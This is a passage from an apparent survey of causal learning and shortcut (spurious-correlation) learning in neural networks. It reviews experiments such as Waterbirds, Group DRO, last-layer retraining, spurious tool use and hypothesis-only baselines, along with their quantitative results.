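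GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and GPT-4 got 92%. On 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C, does A cause C?", they scored 45% and 100%. Zečević and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen their questions, which were already public, but could not check. On six more chain questions that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. No encyclopedia has facts about what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have done more than recite facts. It must at least have learned a pattern of inference that it could apply to new names, though this is a modest ability.

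Calling a model a "parrot" also conflates two complaints. The first is that the model gets its causal facts second-hand, which is equally true of most people who know why mountaintops are cold. The second is that the model cannot tell true causal statements from false ones or work out new ones, which would be a real limitation.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can include the results of interventions. If a scientist sets X to 1 a hundred times and reports that Y was 1 on 51 of them, the report settles the causal direction in the two-variable example for any reader, even one who took no part in the experiment. The internet contains many such reports, from scientific articles to accounts of people debugging software. A learner might pick up from them a general method of intervening on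 each variable, seeing what changes, and then using the result, which it could apply to new causal relations.

To test this, they trained a network to imitate an expert. Each episode used a new random causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert first intervened on every variable and then chose the intervention that would raise a given target the most. D never influenced E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but strongly influenced it in the test graphs. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had given the target its highest value. When there were ten variables and a cue marked the five that mattered, the network also learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations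 it had never seen.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, a game in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the three properties. The model could extend the method to the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had chosen examples that worked well on the first two properties, so the model might do worse with an ordinary prompt.

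These experiments used small graphs without loops, and in the first ones every demonstration came from an expert whose method was guaranteed to work. They still refute the claim that a passively trained system can never handle a causal link absent from its training data. However, the system needs to intervene at test time, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing the variables without intervening was not enough.

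### What success under changed conditions implies

A different approach is to infer what a system must have learned from how it behaves. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that sees part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. The environment then shifts. Each shift either changes variables by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting X to 1 or flipping its value, or picks among such changes at random with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain.

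They proved that if the agent decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions determine the complete causal graph, and all the probabilities, for the variables that influence its score. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximation of the graph and probabilities. The approximate graph may lack some weak causal links, and the errors in the probabilities are proportional to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts.

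The two-variable example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose the agent must guess Y without seeing either variable. With probability q someone sets Y to 0, and otherwise they set X to 1. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when q passes 0.375. If Y causes X, the chance is 0.5(1 − q), so the best guess is 0 whenever q is above zero. An observer who varies q and notes where the agent's guess changes can work out the direction of causation. The proof finds such switching points for every variable that matters.

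The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, which is true of labelling photographs but not of recommending videos when the recommendations change viewers' tastes. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced cases. The agent must also cope with shifts in all the relevant variables, including ones it cannot observe, which is the most demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to have learned less of the graph.

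The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and therefore can't be robust in this sense. The theorem is thus consistent with the two-variable example, and together they imply that no method trained only on the table for X and Y, with no further assumptions, can guarantee good predictions under every shift. A little information about changes can help, though. If the share of cases with X = 1 differs after someone changes Y, then Y affects X, and detecting this doesn't require paired data.

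The 2025 sequel replaces new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that can see the whole state of its environment and has at least two actions. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action. The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps in sequence, including either-or goals, and it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine every P to within

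√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For each pair of incompatible goals in the proof, the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing, and therefore which is more likely to succeed. For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound on the error is about 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. The bound is much less informative for rare events. With n = 101 and P = 0.01, the error could be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent could still have learned little about rare accidents.

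Richens and colleagues proved that one can't learn anything about the probabilities from the choices of agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. But in a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities from an agent that failed completely at some goals, as long as it performed well on average. *General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent sees everything, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't.

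The world model in the sequel isn't a full causal model. If X and Y change at the same moment, the probabilities of moving between states usually fit both X causing Y and Y causing X. An agent can use those probabilities to plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know only when someone interferes with X or Y directly, so adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. The sequel also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the world model, not that the agent plans with it.

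### Searching for stable predictors

A system may not need the whole causal graph to predict one label reliably. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for this purpose. The method compares environments during training and looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in all of them.

Their small example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why this could work. The noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in both environments, while the best multiplier for predicting Y from X₂ is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. That difference is tiny, but with enough data it is detectable and shows that X₂ is an unstable predictor. For a wide class of interventions that leave the mechanism producing Y intact, a predictor is stable across all environments exactly when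 it relies on the direct causes of Y.

Formally, let Φ be the summary, w the classifier applied to it and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The method minimises the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the environments, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. That condition is hard to enforce, so in practice they fix w at the number 1 and minimise

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

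The second term penalizes the model if scaling its outputs up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, because then w = 1 isn't best there and the derivative is not zero. The weight λ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. On the coloured digits, this method scored 66.9% when the colours reversed, much closer to the network trained on grey images than to ordinary training.

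The method's guarantee covers linear models with enough sufficiently different environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many are enough in a model where some features have a fixed relation to the label and dₑ others have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each environment, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than dₑ environments. Otherwise it relies on the unstable features, because some combination of them can happen to have the same relation to the label in every environment. If 100 features of photographs had a relation to the label that varied between hospitals, the method would need photographs from at least 101 hospitals.

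For nonlinear models, they proved that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost like the right one on the training data, yet makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable correlations reverse in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. Gradient descent might not find this predictor, but its existence means that a low penalty in training does not guarantee stability elsewhere.

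Practical results were also disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, with 45,900 networks trained in all. One of the methods was invariant risk minimisation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to invent. It averaged 66.0% on unseen environments, against 67.0% for ordinary training, and none of the other methods beat ordinary training by more than a point. On the coloured digits, averaged over three choices of test environment, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training both scored about 52% when the researchers chose settings such as λ using held-out training data. When they chose settings using data from the test environment, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%.

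The method can work, but a developer has to know when it is working. A model that uses colour scores better on held-out data from the training environments, so choosing settings by that score will tend to favour those that permit the use of colour. The average across the seven datasets is less informative, because most of them change the style of the pictures, for example from photographs to cartoons, rather than the link between a cue and the label.

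### Tests of trained models

Theory does not settle what a given model has learned, so researchers also test models directly. In a much-cited case that Richens and Everitt discuss, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

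In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and looked at how it extrapolated, reasoning that a model that has learned the laws of a domain should use them there. Their main example was a network trained on simulated planetary orbits, which predicted the planets' positions very well. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's law of gravitation, and differed between samples of solar systems. Orbits can be predicted from their regular shapes without knowing about forces, but forces are needed to work out, for example, what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy.

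The two results are compatible, because a network can contain information about the state of its world without using the underlying laws when it learns something new.

Another approach is to ask models causal questions whose answers a program can compute. CLadder, a generator released in 2023, draws a causal graph and some probabilities at random and turns them into a yes-or-no question in English. Recent models get over 90% of these questions right. Clarke, Karn and colleagues found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that the questions contain shortcuts. Many state how likely an outcome is with and without some treatment, then ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the graph. A random forest, a simple classifier built from decision trees, scored 87% using surface features of the text.

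Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" took a model from always right to almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with similar wording, all the leading models they tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance.

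They conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data online. The deletions show convincingly that a high CLadder score is poor evidence of causal reasoning. It is less certain that copied data explains the scores, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. A model that reasons well might also guess a missing graph from the usual form of such questions. The CounterBench result is also odd, because the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% there. Models that fail where such a simple classifier succeeds may be misunderstanding the questions as well as lacking the ability to answer them.

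New generators may do better if they produce more varied problems. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) generates causal questions over random networks of variables, along with logic and planning problems, and reports that these tasks challenged GPT-5. Its code is public, so later models could learn its patterns too. The choice of training problems also affects which cues a model uses. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a model trained only on causal problems with meaningful variable names did much worse than one also trained on problems with random symbols, probably because it had learned to rely on the meanings of the names.

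These weak results contrast with the success of AI systems in mathematics. In late 2026, such systems produced proofs for long-standing open problems. A system can't copy a new proof from its training text, so these systems must do more than repeat that text.

Calculating the effect of an intervention from a known causal graph is also mathematics, and usually much easier than proving a new theorem. It would be surprising if systems that can prove new theorems could not do it, even if other models take shortcuts on CLadder. But the direction of an arrow between X and Y is a fact about the world, and can't be proved from axioms without measurements. Given only the table for X and Y, a perfect mathematician could prove that the answer lies between 0.4 and 0.9, but would need someone to set X to 1 or supply an assumption to narrow that range. The proofs are also weak evidence about prediction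 alone, because the leading laboratories train their models both on text and with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards.

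## Experiments with planted cues

Clarke and colleagues had to guess what was in their models' training data, but researchers can avoid this problem by building the data themselves. They choose a cue, decide how often it will agree with the label, train a model, and test it on examples where the cue is absent or misleading. They can also train a second model on data that differ only in the cue. If the first model fails and the second doesn't, the cue caused the failure. Arjovsky and colleagues used this design with coloured digits. Digits are very simple images, though, and much of the later work on removing shortcuts uses photographs of birds.

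### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds from two existing collections, one of bird photographs with each bird's species and exact outline, and one of photographs of places. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest).

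In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on each background, so there are enough examples of the unusual combinations to measure accuracy on them.

The kind of bird (the label) and the background (the cue) define four groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracies below for a standard image network that was first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained in the ordinary way.

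| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Because the test set has an artificial mix of groups, researchers usually weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The average is then 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6, or 97.3%. It is this high even though the network gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong, because they make up only 1.2% of the training set. If the network got all of them wrong, the average would still be 96.5%. A rule that used only the background would score 95%.

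Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four numbers, here 72.6%. It varies much more than average accuracy between runs of the same method. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and an average of 97.3% from ordinary training with standard settings, and a later paper got 74.9% and 98.1%. The apparent benefit of a removal method therefore depends a good deal on how carefully its inventors tuned the baseline.

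### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so the 56 waterbirds on land initially have about 1% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest possible loss:

minimise over models θ the maximum over groups g of (average loss of θ on g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It also scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group, so groups that the network keeps getting wrong have more influence on training. The aim is a model that performs well on any mixture of the groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies and can't be lower than the worst of them.

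With standard settings, Group DRO lost much of its benefit because the model memorised the exceptions, as can also happen when rare examples are given extra weight. The model reached 100% accuracy on all four groups in training, but only 76.9% on the worst group in testing. On the celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue for hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training.

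Sagawa and colleagues then made memorising harder by raising the penalty on large weights ten-thousandfold. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% with Group DRO, but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training. The fall is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that such penalties can increase reliance on a cue. A network that can't fit every training example will get the rare ones wrong unless the loss penalises errors on them more heavily.

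The model still did worse on small groups in testing than in training, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss for each group, where n is the number of training examples in that group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings reached 91.4%. Simply sampling all four groups equally often reached 88.0%.

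Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, which is a real loss if the birds in later photographs stay in their usual habitats. For this reason, Ye and colleagues question whether worst-group accuracy is a good target. Going by the table, ordinary training is right about 98.6% of the time when bird and background match, and 73.1% when they don't. Group DRO is therefore sure to do better once roughly 28% of the birds are on the wrong background, and the true threshold is probably lower.

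Group DRO also requires someone to name the cue and label it in every training image. The labels don't have to be perfect. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% with ordinary training.

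### Using the network's own mistakes

Just Train Twice, or JTT, doesn't need these labels in the training set. Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary network for a limited time and listed the training images it got wrong. They then trained a new network on data in which each listed image appeared 100 times. The idea is that a network relying on the background will mostly fail on images where the background is misleading.

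The list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. After copying, there were 4,900 of these images, more than the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7%. However, just over half of the list was waterbirds on water, which follow the cue. They were probably listed because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. When Liu and colleagues removed them, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, so part of the benefit came from correcting the shortage of waterbirds.

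JTT still needs some group labels for choosing how long to train the first network and how many copies to make. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5%. About 120 group-labelled validation images were enough to avoid this drop, but with half that number, worst-group accuracy was 76.0%.

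Those images came from a validation set in which Sagawa and colleagues had balanced the backgrounds. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which a developer would get by holding out part of an uncontrolled dataset.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. To distinguish these possibilities, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of the Waterbirds dataset with different cue strengths, then tested them on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

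A network trained on images in which bird and background agreed 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images, but 93.7% on test images with grey backgrounds. With 100% agreement, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey test images. The networks that relied on the background had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the network trained only on grey.

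Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output is roughly the sum of the bird's contribution and the background's. If a gull contributes 2 towards "waterbird" and the forest behind it contributes 3 towards "landbird", the network answers "landbird" even though it has detected the gull. Halving the background's contribution would correct the answer.

Deep feature reweighting replaces only the model's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have computed, with a new one fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO, and the original training images needed no group labels.

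This seems to conflict with gradient starvation, in which an easy cue nearly stops a network from learning the core feature. One likely reason is that the networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they could probably detect many features of birds before training on Waterbirds. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the easy cue and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the two always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still recover the core feature when that feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but did much less well when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the cue and core feature disagreed in 1% or 5% of training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature well in every case. Complete starvation thus seems to require a perfect cue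 and a much harder core feature.

Reweighting a network's features by retraining its last layer has limits. When texture and shape conflict, ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, following shape in only 21.4% of images. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this share to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst groups but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

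### Results in 2026

Waterbirds now leaves little room to measure improvements in removal methods. Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.9% on the worst group by training on balanced backgrounds, so Group DRO's 91.4% in 2019 was already about what a network of that kind achieves with no cue. Most progress since then has come from better pretrained networks. *A²* (2026) reports 94.0% for last-layer retraining on a newer network with 86 million parameters. A network with 1.1 billion parameters scored 94.9% without any group labels when given only the centre of each picture. Cropping helps because the birds tend to be in the middle, a regularity that was not planted. The same crop gave 78.7% with a network of 21 million parameters, and random crops gave 32.4%.

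Methods that do well on Waterbirds score lower on some other datasets. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that Group DRO scored 91.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds and last-layer retraining scored 92.3%. The two methods scored 67.1% and 72.8% on MetaShift, a benchmark of natural photographs, and 76.1% and 87.3% on NICO++, which shows objects in varied surroundings.

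Group DRO also needs some exceptions to learn from. When *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removed all the birds on unusual backgrounds from the training set, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped from 82.2% to 27.6%. Methods that use knowledge from outside the training set can avoid this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents one that removes background information from the representations of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The method worked almost equally well whether 95% or 100% of the training birds matched their backgrounds.

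### Removing a cue at test time

All these methods change the training, which users of a finished language model usually can't do. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) change the input instead. To classify a short biography as an attorney's or a paralegal's, for example, they make one copy with a man's name and pronouns and another with a woman's. These copies are counterfactual edits, which change only the suspected cue, here gender. They then run the model on both copies and take a weighted average of its answers.

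The weights matter because a simple average can be badly calibrated. Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data were women, 95% of the paralegals were men, and the job details alone imply a 70% chance that someone is an attorney. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will put the chance at 98% for the woman's version and 11% for the man's. The simple average is 54%, and to recover 70%, the woman's version needs a weight of 0.68, which is the share of women among training examples with those job details.

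Matton and colleagues proved that the best predictor that ignores the cue is always a weighted average of this kind, with weights equal to those shares. Because the shares depend on the training data, the trained model and unlabelled test data are generally not enough to identify them. In the example, the model would also give 98% and 11% if 99% of the attorneys and about 22% of the paralegals had been women and the job details implied a 91% chance. Someone who sees only the two answers can't tell whether the right figure is 70% or 91%.

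Fixed weights are still useful for ranking examples. Matton and colleagues proved that any fixed weights produce the same order as the best predictor, even though the probabilities are off. They assume that the edit changes only the cue, that the cue and the relevant content are independent given the label, and that the model has learned the training probabilities exactly.

They also proposed estimating the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if the model has learned the distribution of the texts as well as the labels, so they added checks that switch to equal weights when that assumption seems doubtful.

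To test the method, they fine-tuned six language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on data with a planted cue and reversed the cue at test time. One task was to grade solutions to mathematics problems, with the user's opinion as the cue. They measured how often a model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. Without edits, the models scored 0.06 because they followed the user's opinion almost every time. With edits, they scored 0.73, similar to the 0.69 for models fine-tuned on balanced data. On the biographies, the edits raised the score from 0.27 to 0.93.

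Without any fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.11 on the mathematics task when the opinions were mostly wrong, so they already had this shortcut. Editing raised the score to 0.61. Like Group DRO, editing requires someone to know the cue in advance.

### Sentence patterns and model size

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a subtler cue, the grammar of a sentence. They trained models to supply the second item in pairs taken from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, when given the first. The 21,606 training examples covered locations, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own sentence patterns (fixed sequences of parts of speech). For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. All the patterns expressed the same vague relation, so a model that relied on meaning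 would answer equally well with any of them.

They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and then swapped the patterns between subject areas. The table shows the share of correct answers for the versions that had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Pattern from training | Reworded sentence | Pattern from another subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
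| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Swapping the patterns lowered scores by 0.41 to 0.54, and the largest model's score fell the most. The smallest model also did badly on the reworded sentences, so most of its drop may be due to unfamiliar wording rather than the other subject area. The largest model's score fell by only 0.10 on the reworded sentences, but by 0.54 when the pattern belonged to another subject area. Its results are therefore the clearest evidence that a model has learned to associate grammar with subject matter.

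Replacing key words with their opposites hardly affected the models, which still scored 0.90 to 0.93 within the original subject area. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that syntax can override meaning. This result is weaker evidence than the swap, because a model might answer from a memorized association between Paris and its country, however the sentence describes the relation. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction training showed the same general pattern.

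Other studies suggest that size alone doesn't remove such associations. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted various material in the pretraining data of models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that its effect generally grew with size. Some of that material was made-up facts, though, and learning those more accurately isn't really a flaw. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that shared the same fine-tuning data. All three picked up accidental habits, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

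The bird results look different because pretraining on other pictures, where nobody had planted the Waterbirds cue, let the larger image network score much higher. Larger models start a new task with better core features, but a cue in the new training data still helps them fit that data. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so much larger models might behave differently.

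### Cues that trigger tools

A shortcut can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to use web search and a Python interpreter, rewarding it for correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical. In one run, every factual question began with a line naming a web index as its source. This line was irrelevant to whether the question required a search.

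They then added the line to school mathematics problems, and the share of search calls rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, raised the share of search calls by 9.5 percentage points on the same problems and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

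Yang and colleagues added cues suggesting code to the mathematics questions, but these cues didn't make the model run much more Python on factual questions. They attribute this to the model's competence with the tools. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics barely moved. A plausible mechanism is that rewards strengthen whatever the model did in successful attempts, including searching after seeing the cue, and there was little such improvement for Python. However, search was the only tool the model learned to use well, so the experiment can't fully separate competence from other differences between the tools.

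The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers put code-like cues on the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points. They also varied how often the answer-tag cue went with factual questions. On harder mathematics problems, the cue raised searches by 21.7 points when it went with factual questions 100% of the time, by 11.7 points at 80%, and not at all at 70%. The apparent threshold is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and searches rose by 2.1 points even at 50%, where the cue carried no information.

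Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. Cue-driven searches fell to almost zero without a loss of accuracy. Unlike Group DRO, this method doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, although someone still has to suspect a problem with the tool calls.

### Which cues real data contain

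Experiments with planted cues can show that a model will learn a certain kind of shortcut, how strong the cue must be, and whether a remedy works against it. Because the experimenter chooses the cue and its strength, the results don't reveal which cues are in a real collection or how strong they are there. A method that scores well on Waterbirds, for example, has dealt with one cue that was known in advance. Ye and colleagues point out that a model may start relying on other spurious correlations while a developer is removing the targeted one.

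Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from a public collection of instructions, which is closer to real data. When they swapped sentence patterns on a task about the sentiment of tweets, the score of OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.85 to 0.48. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.46, while that of Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. They knew what to look for from the experiment with planted cues, but its drops of 0.41 to 0.54 would have greatly overstated the problem in Llama.

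*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identifies 124 spurious patterns in real questions about images. The 15 vision-language models in the study often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some patterns helped models with others they had not seen, but reduced their overall performance. Other work uses automated searches to find unknown cues.

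## Tests that change or withhold parts of the input

Researchers can look for cues that nobody planted by removing information the task requires and checking whether a model still succeeds. This test became well known through natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Nobody should be able to do this reliably from the hypothesis alone.

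### Hiding the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

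The cues came from the way people wrote the data. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis, and many used quick methods. To contradict a caption, they added a negation such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions probably encouraged this. Its caption described two dogs running through a field, and its hypotheses used "animals outdoors" for entailment and added "to catch a stick" for neutral.

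Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. On six, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, it scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published system scored 80.6% with them. They point out that knowledge of the world can also help a reader guess the label without the premise. For example, anyone who knows some biology can see that a science text is likely to support "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes".

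A high score without the premise shows that the data contain cues, but not that a model given both sentences uses them. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. A model that used only the classifier's cues would have got every hard pair wrong, so this model made considerable use of the premise. The 21-point gap suggests that it also used the cues, though the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too.

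Deleting the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then indicates that a hypothesis is neutral or entailed. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar cues in model-written hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models seem to produce some of the same cues.

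### Image questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks, but left out the pictures without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description.

Those percentages include lucky guesses. On 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the pictures and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 41.5 and 23.8, which means the model kept 57% of its accuracy above chance.

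Asadi and colleagues then deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49% (1 − 0.8³), which means that far fewer than three quarters of the questions can be answered from the text without guessing. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, which is below chance. A model that often keeps its text-based answer after seeing the picture would score this low, because the filter left only questions where that answer was wrong.

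Developers who check for this problem usually tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than without it in most categories, so the usual check can miss some of the cues the model uses.

*ASTERISM* (2026) applied a stricter filter to 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks, most of them designed to test reasoning across several images. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of the questions, and the text alone was enough for another 3.0%. To limit the effect of lucky guesses, the first stage of the filter removed a question only if four models all answered it correctly from one image under every rotation of the answer options.

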